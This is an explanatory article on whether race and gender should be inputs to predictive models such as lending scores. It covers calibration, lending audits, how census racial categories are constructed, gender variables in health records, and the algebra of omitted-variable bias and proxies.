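# Race and gender as inputs to predictive models, and whether they can be separated from the social processes that produce them

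## What the dispute over race and gender as inputs is about

Predictive models use recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to default on a loan, fall ill or commit another crime. Researchers in fair machine learning, which studies how the benefits and errors of such models are distributed across groups, disagree about whether race and gender should be among those facts. Part of the disagreement is technical, because leaving a fact out changes the predictions, and part is legal, because discrimination law restricts what a decision-maker may consider. A later, philosophical part concerns what race and gender are, and whether they can be separated from the wages, neighborhoods and treatment that go with them.

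Suppose someone applies for a personal loan online. They enter their income, employer, debts and the purpose of the loan, and the lender's software estimates the chance that they will default. The lender uses the estimate to set the interest rate or to refuse the loan. The software's developers have to decide whether to include the applicant's race or gender as an input.

### Inputs, labels and predictions

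The builder of a lending model starts with a table of past loans, with a row for each borrower and a column for each recorded fact. The columns the model uses to make predictions are its inputs. Another column holds the label, the recorded outcome the builder wants to predict, which here is whether the borrower defaulted. Training searches for a formula that turns the inputs into numbers that fit the labels as closely as possible. For a new applicant, whose label is not yet known, the formula gives a prediction, such as a 10% risk of default.

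The label a model predicts can differ from the thing people care about. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a US health tool, applied to roughly 200 million people a year, that predicted the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how sick the patient was. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so their care generally cost less. They made up 17.7% of the patients selected for extra help, and correcting the bias would have raised their share to 46.5%. Default is a better label for lenders than cost was for hospitals, but it exists only for people who got a loan.

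A protected attribute is a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts differential treatment. For US lenders, the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) lists sex, race, color, religion, national origin, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. Everybody has a race and a sex, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the term "protected groups", which implies that only some people belong to one. The law does not restrict every attribute equally. Under the current regulation, set out in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as it does not count old age against anyone. Lenders may not consider race or sex in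 any aspect of the transaction, with narrow exceptions.

An aware model takes the protected attribute as an input, and a blind model does not. A blind model's predictions can still differ sharply between groups, because the groups differ in the inputs it does use.

Researchers often compare the two kinds of model by their calibration. A model is calibrated if, among people with the same predicted risk, the outcome occurs at that rate in every group. For example, if a calibrated model assigns a 10% risk of default to 100 women and 100 men, about 10 of the women and 10 of the men should default.

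- If 10 of the women and 10 of the men default, the model is calibrated for both at that level of risk.
- If 6 of the women and 14 of the men default, the overall rate is still 10%, but the model overestimates the women's risk and underestimates the men's.

An applicant's gender can still help predict default even when the lender already has the model's prediction. Carey and Wu place calibration in a family of criteria called sufficiency, which requires that group membership add no information about the outcome once the prediction is known.

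### Whether to delete the column or keep it

One argument for removing race and gender from a model's inputs is that lenders should judge applicants on their own finances. A higher default rate among people of the same sex is a poor reason to turn down someone who has never missed a payment, even when the statistic is right. US credit law applies a strong version of this principle when it forbids lenders to use aggregate statistics about how likely any category of people is to bear or rear children, even if the statistics are accurate. Excluding race and sex was also an obvious remedy for prejudice when Congress passed the credit and housing laws about fifty years ago, because individual loan officers then decided who got a loan and on what terms.

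Defenders of keeping race and gender as inputs reply that the same fact can mean different things in different groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) repeats an old example in which the most talented members of a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the general population does the reverse. A recruiter who ignores group membership, and so follows the majority's pattern, will hire from finance and unintentionally harm the minority's talented engineers by passing them over.

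Something similar happens in real lending. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 three-year loans that a US online platform made in 2019. They had every risk variable the platform's model used but not its risk scores, which the platform withheld, so they trained a blind model on the same variables. It was well calibrated for men and for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it clearly underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's returns were consistent with these errors. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year, against 8.3% for men, and loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for the other groups. The platform was therefore charging women too much for their actual risk and Black borrowers too little.

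Adding race and gender to the model affected who bore its errors much more than how many errors it made. It fixed the calibration for every group but barely changed how well the model ranked applicants overall. The chance that a randomly chosen defaulter got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer went from 0.665 to 0.667, a change within the margin of error.

Both sides can cite this audit. Compared with the blind model, the aware model would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points. But it would have lowered Black applicants' approval rate by 3 points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, so the audit only partly supports the common argument that awareness protects disadvantaged groups. The audit covers a single lender, and its race and gender data are estimates that the platform derived from names and places of residence because the law bars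 lenders from asking.

US lenders used to face legal risk with either kind of model. Courts recognized both disparate treatment, deciding on the basis of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, using a neutral practice that produces unjustified gaps between groups. An aware model would be disparate treatment, and the pricing gaps from a blind one could, in the view of Coots and colleagues, amount to disparate impact. The second risk shrank in April 2026, when the CFPB dropped disparate impact under the credit law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, gives July 21 as the rule's effective date. The regulation now bans neutral criteria only if they act as proxies for a protected attribute and someone designed or applied them with that intention.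 The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the change on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The ban on race and sex as inputs has not changed, so the lender with the online form must still use a blind model, even if it is miscalibrated.

### What both sides take for granted

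People who want to delete race from a model's inputs and people who want to keep it both assume that race is one column among many in a table, which a builder can remove or add without changing anything else. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) reject this assumption. They argue that race is a structural, institutional and relational phenomenon, and that fairness research is wrong to treat it as a fixed attribute of a person.

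The lending audit helps illustrate their argument. Black borrowers defaulted more often than the blind model predicted. Coots and colleagues say they cannot pin down the cause, but one possibility they mention is that borrowers with the same income may differ in whether they have friends or relatives who can help them through a bad month. If that is right, the race column in the aware model carried information about other people's money. Who has relatives with money to spare depends at least partly on who could get jobs, houses and loans a generation earlier. That history also affected applicants' incomes and addresses, and it contributed to the defaults. Most of it therefore remains in the data even if race is deleted, and keeping race adds a summary of some more of it under a label that suggests a trait of the applicant.

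If this criticism is right, neither a blind model nor an aware one deals with race or gender alone. Someone could accept all of it and still favor a blind model, on the ground that applicants should not be penalized for their position in an unjust arrangement, or an aware one, on the ground that women should not be overcharged.

### Three meanings of "separate"

Whether race and gender can be separated from the social processes that produce them depends on what "separate" means. Writers use that word, along with "remove", "isolate" and "control for", in at least three ways.

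**Statistical separation** means removing a protected attribute from a model so that no information about it affects the output. If a lender achieved this for gender, nobody could guess from the risk scores, with better than chance success, which applicants were women. Deleting the column is usually not enough, since occupation and shopping habits may give gender away. (Researchers call an input that does the work of a protected attribute a proxy, and dispute what exactly this requires.)

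Full statistical separation has a price, which Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, work out. Once the scores carry no trace of the group, they have the same distribution in both groups, and therefore the same average. If the scores were also calibrated in each group, each group's average score would equal its actual default rate. So when the default rates differ, calibration has to fail for somebody. There is a limit on accuracy as well. For yes-or-no predictions,

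error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ |default rate in A − default rate in B|

so with default rates of 20% and 12%, the two error rates must add up to at least 8 percentage points, however good the data, and the whole of that cost may land on one group. Parikh and colleagues also found the removal itself surprisingly hard. Most of the well-known methods they tried left group information behind.

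**Causal separation** means isolating the effect of a protected attribute from the effects of the features that accompany it. An economist attempts it when asking how much of a gap in default rates between women and men comes from gender itself and how much from women's lower pay. One popular standard, counterfactual fairness, relies on this separation. It requires that a loan decision would have been the same if the applicant's race or gender had been different. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that all the applicant's other attributes remain constant. That condition matters because an applicant who had been of another race from birth might well have gone to another school and earned another salary, and the data alone don't determine which of these to hold fixed.

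**Conceptual separation** means defining race or gender without mentioning the social relations in which it is found. One can state a person's height without mentioning anyone else, but explaining what a tenant is requires mentioning landlords. The question is whether race and gender are more like height or more like being a tenant.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An engineer could remove all information about gender from a set of scores without knowing how gender affected the applicants' incomes. Someone might hold that race makes no sense apart from social relations, yet think that an experimenter can measure what happens when the name on a job application changes.

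### How the question arose

Early in the technical literature, *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) named and criticized "fairness through blindness", the practice of ignoring attributes such as sex or race. Later writers mostly call it fairness through unawareness. The paper objected that other data contain redundant encodings of the missing attribute. In its example, deleting the fields for sex and romantic interest from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that the user is gay, because his friendships may reveal it.

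"Fairness Through Awareness" requires a model to treat similar people similarly. "Awareness" here means having a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand, not putting race back in as an input. The rule is D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), which means that the chances of each outcome for persons x and y may differ by no more than the distance d between them. Two equally creditworthy applicants, at distance zero, must therefore have the same chance of a loan. Dwork and colleagues conceded that finding the measure was among the most challenging parts of their proposal, and that comparisons across groups might need human insight as well as data.

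Much of the work that followed compared groups by their statistics instead. It was shaped by a public argument over COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending. According to Carey and Wu, the news organization ProPublica showed that the tool wrongly flagged people as future offenders at different rates across groups, while other researchers found that it met criteria from the calibration family. Theorists then proved that no model can equalize both false positive and false negative rates and stay calibrated unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Other researchers turned to causal diagrams, in which arrows run from race or sex to its supposed effects, hoping that a model of how the data arose would settle questions that correlations could not.

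All of these approaches needed a variable for the group, but few of the people using them asked what the variable stood for. Hanna and colleagues raised this question in December 2019. They also criticized research practice, asking other researchers to take seriously how they conceive of racial categories and turn them into data. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that the field had many definitions of fairness between groups but had paid very little attention to what a group is. They also argued that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

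## How race and gender become columns in a dataset

Before a model can use or ignore race, someone has to record it for each person in the dataset. That requires a list of permitted values and a way of choosing among them, and the people who build models seldom control either. The best-known dispute in fair machine learning concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica took defendants' race from the records of the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which sorted people into Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the office assigned people to these categories, and he did not know. Police may record race from what the person says, from other state records or from an officer's impression, and practice varies between municipalities.

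### Who picks the value

People choose their own race and gender categories on a census form, but only from the options listed. At a police station, an official may choose for them. Survey interviewers, and the annotators who label photographs for image datasets, go by what they see or hear. A statistician uses the categories to count a population, while a police officer uses them to describe someone so that a colleague can recognize that person.

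Software can also guess a person's race. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) describes a Facebook feature that let US advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity", with African American, Hispanic and Asian American as the options. Facebook inferred this affinity from the pages and posts users engaged with, without ever asking them their race. Its representatives maintained that affinity was not race, but it was close enough to race to be used for discrimination. ProPublica discovered that advertisers could use the feature to keep those groups from seeing housing ads, which is illegal, and Facebook then withdrew it.

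Lenders and their auditors more often guess from a name and an address, as the platform in the audit by Coots and colleagues did. A common method applies Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose everyone is Black or White and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black. One neighborhood holds three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population. The odds that a resident with that surname is Black are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one, a probability of 67%. If the same person moves to a neighborhood with the opposite ratio, the odds become 0.4 × 1 to 0.6 × 3, and the probability falls to 18%. The formula assumes that surname and neighborhood are independent within each race. It tends to misclassify Black people in mostly White neighborhoods and White people in mostly Black ones, so an audit that relies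 on its guesses is partly comparing neighborhoods.

### Where the lists come from

Most US datasets take their racial categories, directly or indirectly, from the federal government. The first census, in 1790, separated free White people from "all other free persons" and slaves. By 1870 the census had a category for "mulatto", and in 1890 it added "quadroon" for people with one-fourth Black ancestry. It dropped the mulatto category in 1900, restored it in 1910 and 1920, and dropped it permanently in 1930, when it adopted the rule that any African ancestry made a person Negro. Benthall and Haynes's account implies that a man with one Black and one White parent could be classified as mulatto in 1920 and Negro in 1930, even though nothing about him had changed.

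In 1960 the Census Bureau began asking people to identify their own race, which interviewers had done in earlier censuses. Hanna and colleagues cite a demographer who called this a "fundamental redefinition of race". A researcher who compares the 1950 and 1960 figures is comparing how interviewers saw people with how people saw themselves, even though the column has the same name in both years.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that coordinates federal statistics, set the first government-wide standard for data on race and ethnicity in 1977. OMB (2024) attributes the standard largely to the government's new duties to enforce civil rights laws. The standard had five groups, and its use spread to large companies, schools and nonprofits. OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into two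 categories, made Hispanic origin an ethnicity with its own question, and let people report more than one race.

The two-question format worked badly for many Latinos, who saw no race category that fitted them. According to the Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force (2026), a coalition concerned with census data, more than 43% of Hispanic respondents in 2020 either gave no race or were counted as "Some Other Race". The 2024 revision therefore merged the two questions. The form now has at least seven categories (OMB, 2024): White, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African, which is new. People may tick several. OMB calls the categories "sociopolitical constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically. Some researchers and members of the public objected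 that Afro-Latinos might now tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and so not be counted as Black.

The revision is officially in effect, but only some agencies have adopted it. OMB gave agencies until March 2029 to change their forms, then extended the deadline to September 28, 2029, and is now reconsidering the changes, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census that would reshape voting* (2026). The Census Bureau had planned to switch its largest survey, the American Community Survey, in 2027, but abandoned the plan in May 2026. For now, a person of Egyptian descent may be recorded as White in one federal dataset and as Middle Eastern or North African in another.

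In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed that the 2030 census not ask about race or ethnicity. It argues that the count "should be colorblind" and calls race an immaterial personal characteristic (Census Bureau, 2026). The American Community Survey could still ask about them. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the bureau could also take race from existing government records. Civil rights advocates object that officials would then decide what race people are, which would partly undo the 1960 change that let people report their own race. The bureau has not said whether records would replace people's own answers. Public comment closed on November 2, and the campaign Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 submissions. The bureau must give Congress its list of topics by April 1, 2027.

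Other countries have defined racial categories for different purposes. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, describe how Mexico's post-revolutionary government promoted a mixed, or mestizo, identity that suited its plans for industrialization. Indigenous people could join it by assimilating and adopting modern technology. Under the 1930 US rule, by contrast, a person with a Black ancestor could not become White, whatever they did. People can also change category when they move between countries. Benthall and Haynes mention Latin Americans of European ancestry who become Hispanic when they reach the United States.

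### One person, several values

A 2015 Census Bureau test of different questions on about 1.2 million housing units showed how much the list of categories affects answers. Among people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, 85.5% reported only "White" when the form had no box for them, compared with 20% when it had one. The comparison is between forms, so it does not show particular individuals changing their answers, but the 65-point gap means that a large share of them would have answered differently on the other form.

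The value can change again after the person has answered. Clerks and software assign each response a numeric code, a step the Census Bureau (2024) calls coding, and the code determines the person's published category. About 3.5 million people wrote in a Middle Eastern or North African identity in 2020, and the bureau counted most of them as White in its published tables. The number of Americans recorded as having two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, and the bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing. In a model trained on both years, that share could appear as a change in the population.

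The same person's race can also be recorded differently in different sources. Hanna and colleagues cite the sociologist Pamela Oliver, who found such differences between records within a single jurisdiction in her work on Wisconsin prisons. They also cite health studies in which people's own answers differed from their medical records or from an interviewer's classification. Death certificates show similar mismatches.

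Some of these differences may not be random. The sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner found that how Americans classified their own race, and how others classified it, changed after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare. Similarly, a study of Hungarians of mixed descent found that they were more likely to identify as Roma when they were in economic hardship. Critics attribute the American result to measurement error. If Saperstein and Penner are right, a race value that an official enters after an arrest is partly a consequence of the arrest, and a reoffending model that uses it indirectly uses some of the person's criminal record.

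Hanna and colleagues conclude that "race" in a dataset can refer to several different variables. They adapt a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth:

| Dimension | Usual measurement | Suited to studying |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open-ended question | Voting, attitudes, social networks |
| Self-classification | Box on a form | Population change, illness rates |
| Observed race, from appearance | Interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
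| Observed race, after interaction | Interviewer's judgment after hearing an accent or surname | Discrimination at work and in housing |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin color, hair, facial features | Discrimination, gaps in criminal justice |

In their view, fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute because its definitions of fairness need a variable with a few values that can stand for any group. Demographic parity, for instance, requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The formula works the same way for Black and White borrowers as for left-handed and right-handed ones, so researchers can apply it without asking how people were assigned to groups or why one group ranks below another.

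Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to first consider whether they need a racial breakdown at all. In one survey of predictive policing, nine of thirteen police jurisdictions had fed their systems data from periods when they were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices, a problem that could be seen without a race column. Where race is needed, researchers should state their categories and reasons, choose the dimension of race that fits the harm, and collect more than one measure if they can. They should not equate race with appearance, even when a photograph is all they have. Hanna and colleagues also want the work to start from what the affected communities regard as unjust.

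The dimension of race that a dataset records can change the result of an audit. Suppose a loan officer turns applicants away after hearing their names on the phone. The relevant race is the one the officer assumes, so an audit based on the applicants' own answers will put some of the victims in the wrong group. One study compared five ways of classifying people by race and found that each gave a different picture of inequality. But researchers can rarely choose which dimension to use. Hanna and colleagues concede that most fairness work has to rely on census categories or some other bureaucratic list.

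### What fairness researchers put in the column

Abdu and colleagues examined how researchers defined race in practice. They started with every paper from 2018 to 2020, the first three years of the field's main conference, now known as FAccT. They kept those whose abstracts mentioned fairness, bias, discrimination or disparities and whose text mentioned race, and dropped the extended abstracts. The first author read the remaining 60 papers line by line, noting how each one defined race and whether it gave a reason.

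Of the 60 papers, 24 used no racial categories and 12 left them abstract, for whoever applied the method to fill in. The other 24 used 14 different schemes, and some used more than one. Eleven compared only Black and White people or close equivalents, three divided people into White and non-White, two divided them into Black and non-Black, and two used skin tone. Eight had more than two categories. Although 27 papers described race in terms of legal protection, none used the exact categories of the US census.

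Only 3 of the 24 papers disclosed what they did with multiracial people. One gave them a "mixed" category, another counted them as "other" and the third left them out.

Only 9 of the 24 justified their scheme. Of all 60 papers, 13 gave some justification, and a few gave more than one. Five cited relevance, for instance to racial divisions in the United States. Four cited earlier research, four cited the available data, and four cited technical constraints, such as an algorithm that accepts only two groups. Three cited qualities like consistency and precision. Some of the reasons were weak. One paper merged race and ethnicity because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had stored them that way. Another had no sensitive attribute in its data, so it used the first two-valued column.

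Abdu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of racial groups can reasonably vary, because different groups are relevant to different harms. But an unexplained choice can hide a disparity. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of White applicants, 4% of Asian applicants and 16% of Black applicants, and there are equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants. A White/non-White comparison would show a 10% error rate for both groups, so the model would look fair.

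These counts cover one conference in its early years and rely on one reader's coding. An author may also have had good reasons that they left out of the paper. Abdu and colleagues note that the conference has since become more self-critical.

### Sex and gender in health records

Gender has had less of this scrutiny. In an influential audit of face-analysis software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru replaced race labels with a dermatologist's scale of skin types because racial labels are unstable. Hanna and colleagues observe that they did not rethink gender in the same way.

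In *Sex Trouble* (2022), Kendra Albert and Maggie Delano discuss machine learning on electronic health records, with HIV risk prediction as their main example. They call the habit of substituting sex for gender, or gender for sex, "sex/gender slippage". They use "sex confusion" for a second problem, which is that a single variable labeled "sex" can mean many things. An "F" might come from a birth certificate, an insurance card or the patient's own answer, and a later user of the data usually cannot tell which. Albert and Delano also criticize the assumption that sex assigned at birth is the relevant variable for most questions.

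Recording gender only as "M" or "F" can lead to errors for transgender patients. If a clinic sends cervical screening reminders only to patients marked "F", it will miss transgender men who have a cervix and are marked "M". An HIV model that treats every "M" with male partners as a gay man will include transgender women who are marked "M" and have male partners, although their circumstances and risks may differ. Because there are few transgender patients, a model can make wrong predictions for most of them and still score well on average.

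Here it helps to split the column. A clinic can record whether a patient has a cervix, which hormones they take and how they identify, and each task can draw on the fact it needs. The same approach gets less far with race. A race label can give way to more specific facts about ancestry or skin tone, but no organ or hormone level stands behind it in the way a cervix stands behind many uses of "F". (Clinics have nonetheless used race to interpret lung tests, as if it did.)

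### Measuring segregation without racial labels

Benthall and Haynes think researchers would face a dilemma even if they documented every category with care. A system that ignores race will learn the inequality in its data and reproduce it when allocating loans or jobs. A system that takes race into account has to sort people into categories that originally ranked them, which helps preserve those categories. They describe a cycle in which officials and others assign people to races, institutions segregate them accordingly, the segregated groups fare differently, and the differences make the categories seem real.

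The evidence is not equally strong on both sides of the dilemma. The lending audit measured how a model blind to race and gender affects women and Black borrowers. Nobody has measured how much a race column in a lender's database strengthens race as an institution. Benthall and Haynes argue from history that it does, noting for example that civil rights law had to reuse the categories of the segregation it abolished.

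Their way out is to find segregated groups in the data without using racial labels:

1. For each person, record yes-or-no features related to appearance (perhaps from photographs), social class and national origin.
2. Add up the features of everyone in a neighborhood and normalize the totals, for instance by turning them into shares of residents.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the combination of features that varies most between neighborhoods.
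4. Score each person on that combination and split people into groups at a threshold.
5. Use those groups, in place of race, in a method that equalizes a model's treatment of groups.

A second version replaces neighborhoods with pairs of people who are connected in a social network.

Benthall and Haynes have not implemented the design, but an invented example shows a weakness in it. Take four neighborhoods of equal size and two features, dark skin and low income. Residents with dark skin make up 70% of two neighborhoods and 30% of the other two. Within each pair, 90% of residents have low incomes in one neighborhood and 10% in the other. The variance between neighborhoods is 0.2² = 0.04 for skin and 0.4² = 0.16 for income, and the two are uncorrelated, so step 3 picks out income alone and the method sorts people into rich and poor. A lender could treat those two groups equally and still treat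 poor Black applicants worse than poor White ones.

Skin color would appear as the second component, and Benthall and Haynes say that further components may reflect other elements of racial segregation. But somebody has to recognize which component is the racial one. To check this, they propose comparing the components with people's racial labels, which brings back the categories they hoped to do without. They add that a mismatch could reveal a previously unrecognized form of discrimination. A sociologist could use that finding, but it would not help a lender that has to show it does not discriminate by race.

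Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but reject the proposal to replace race with groups based on residential segregation. Race has power because people believe in it and act on it, so in their view a race-like substitute avoids the problem. Residential segregation may also be the wrong guide to what happens in courts or schools. And people would read the new groups as races anyway, just as customers of genetic ancestry tests interpret their results in racial terms despite scientists' warnings.

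Benthall and Haynes make a more modest suggestion in the same paper that holds up better. They want every racial label in a dataset to come with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. If Broward County had kept such notes, ProPublica could have explained the race column in its dataset.

### Whether to collect the data at all

Notes of that kind make the data more informative, and so more useful to anyone who wants to misuse them. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), McKane Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve describe the risks of collecting demographic data to make algorithms fairer. Individuals may lose privacy, be put in the wrong category or have their answers used in ways they never expected. Communities may face more surveillance and lose the power to decide for themselves what counts as unfair treatment. Such data can also easily serve another purpose. Facebook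 built its affinity feature to sell advertising, but the feature gave landlords a way to exclude people.

Supporters of collecting such data argue that nobody can measure a disparity without it. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reports Paul Starr's argument against dropping race from the census. Starr is coeditor of *The American Prospect*. A group's death rate is its deaths divided by its population, and the census supplies the population. Most government and private surveys also use the census to check that their samples are representative. Starr also objects to a plan to end the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workers. These reports cover roughly 50 million people and show who works in which jobs.

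Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on who holds the data and what they may do with them. A lender can keep race out of its model while an auditor uses it to check the results, which gives fewer people access than putting it in every loan file. Guessing race from names and addresses avoids asking applicants, but it still requires official counts of each race by surname and by neighborhood, which in the United States come largely from the census.

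## What a model learns when the column is left out

A lender can leave race and gender out of its model, but default rates in the training data still differ between groups. Because training fits the model to those defaults as closely as possible, the model can recover part of the group difference through any input related to the missing attribute. The formula for omitted-variable bias gives the amount it recovers.

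### The omitted-variable result

Let g be a person's group, coded 0 or 1, and let x be some other input. Suppose the expected outcome is

a + bx + cg

Here b is the effect of x on the prediction among people of the same group, and c is the difference between the groups among people with the same x. A blind model has only x to work with. To find the slope it will learn, write g as the best straight-line guess from x plus a remainder:

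g = d + δx + r

The slope δ comes from regressing g on x, and r is uncorrelated with x. Putting this in place of g gives

(a + cd) + (b + cδ)x + cr

A linear model that sees only x can do nothing with r, so its coefficient on x becomes b + cδ.

The short note *omitted variable bias* (2015) works through the same result for wages. Suppose employers pay Black workers less than White workers with the same education, and Black workers also have less education on average. A wage model without race will then overstate what a year of schooling is worth and predict wages that are too low for people who left school early. More data will not remove this bias, because the extra term cδ is zero only if the groups don't differ at a given x (c = 0) or if x and g are unrelated (δ = 0).

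The algebra holds whether or not group membership causes anything. The coefficient c reflects whatever else differs between the groups when x is the same. In lending, that might be whether applicants have relatives with savings.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two groups of borrowers, g = 0 and g = 1, are the same size. Each borrower has either a thin credit file (x = 1), with little record of past loans, or a thick one (x = 0). In group 0, 20% have thin files, and in group 1, 80% do. The true default rate is 0.05 + 0.10x + 0.20g.

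| Borrowers | Share of all borrowers | Actual default rate | Blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, thick file | 40% | 5% | 9% |
| Group 0, thin file | 10% | 15% | 31% |
| Group 1, thick file | 10% | 25% | 9% |
| Group 1, thin file | 40% | 35% | 31% |

The blind model has to give the same prediction to everyone with the same kind of file, so it learns the average for each kind. Four in five borrowers with thick files are in group 0, so the average for thick files is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. For thin files the proportions are reversed, and the average is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 35% = 31%.

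The model therefore adds 22 percentage points for a thin file, although a thin file raises the risk by only 10 points in either group. The formula gives the same answer. Group 1 makes up 20% of the people with thick files and 80% of those with thin ones, so δ is 0.6, and b + cδ is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.22. The model adds the other 12 points because someone with a thin file probably belongs to group 1. It overestimates risk most for members of group 0 with thin files, predicting 31% when their true risk is 15%.

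The thin-file penalty only partly makes up for the missing column. The model predicts an average default rate of 13.4% for group 0 (0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 31%), when the actual rate is 7%. For group 1 it predicts 26.6%, when the actual rate is 33%. So the model predicts more defaults among people with thin files partly because of the group difference, and its average prediction is still 6.4 points too high for group 0 and 6.4 points too low for group 1. A lender that checks calibration only for its borrowers as a whole will not notice these errors, because 9% of the people with a prediction of 9% default, as do 31% of those with a prediction of 31%.

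*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes auditors who use the change in slope, here from 0.10 to 0.22, as a sign that an input is acting as a proxy.

### Many weak clues

The blind model in the example predicts a gap of 13.2 points between the groups, while the actual gap is 26. For a linear model of this kind, the predicted gap has two parts:

predicted gap = b × (difference in average x) + c × R²

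R², the share of the variation in g that x accounts for, is 0.36 here, so the gap is 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.36 = 0.132. The credit file lets the model recover 36% of the 20-point group difference. With more inputs, the first term becomes a sum over all of them, and R² measures how well they predict g together. If they predict g perfectly, the blind model and the aware model make identical predictions.

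Inputs that are each only weakly correlated with gender can together predict it accurately. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. Suppose that 55% of women and 45% of men visit a certain website. Guessing someone's gender from that site alone is right 55% of the time. Now take many such sites, with visits to each independent of the others within each gender, and guess "woman" for anyone who has visited more than half of them. With 25 sites the guess is right about 69% of the time, with 101 sites 84%, and with 401 sites 98%. In practice, visits to different sites are correlated, so accuracy rises more slowly, but a browsing history can include thousands of sites.

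*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) found the same pattern in a model trained on a standard dataset about crime in US communities. The single input most closely associated with race scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while a combination of 58 of the 90 inputs scored at least 0.85. Exempting any one input from scrutiny made little difference, because the others still combined into a proxy nearly as strong.

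*Classification* acknowledges that a small set of inputs, chosen to be roughly independent of one another, may not reveal the protected attribute. Leaving out the column then changes the predictions considerably, which some researchers see as a reason to do it. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, compared models that used the protected attribute with models that did not, on two US census datasets and one of Swiss job seekers. Leaving out the attribute lowered accuracy by less than 1% in every comparison and reduced the gap between groups in favorable predictions by roughly 15% to 80%. For race in the US data, the reduction was around 20%, generally smaller than for sex.

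They also imitated an Austrian system that would deny job training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. Using the Swiss data and a model built from decision trees, they found that the aware version excluded 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men, while the blind version excluded 6.1% of women and 4.5% of men. The blind version ranked people almost as well, scoring 0.697 on the measure used in the lending audit, compared with 0.700 for the aware version.

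These results fit the algebra. A blind model shrinks the group difference whenever the other inputs reveal the group imperfectly, as in the credit example, where 26 points become 13.2. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the prediction is for. A smaller gap helps women if the model is used to decide who is excluded from training. But overall accuracy can stay the same while the errors move from one group to another, and Höltgen and Oliver did not test whether the predicted risks were right for each group. They say that leaving out the attribute is not enough to make a model fair.

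### Deleting the clues one by one

An obvious next step is to delete proxies, the other inputs from which a model can infer race or gender. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this a popular approach and notes that policymakers may expect developers to find and remove strong proxies.

In the credit example there is only one such input. Without it, the model predicts a 20% risk for everyone, which removes the gap between the groups' predictions. The model also stops distinguishing people with thin files from people with thick ones, although their default rates differ by 10 points within each group. Deleting the input removes both the 12 points that the model had wrongly attributed to file thickness and the 10 it had attributed correctly. Deleting any input that is related to the group and also predicts the outcome for other reasons has the same effect.

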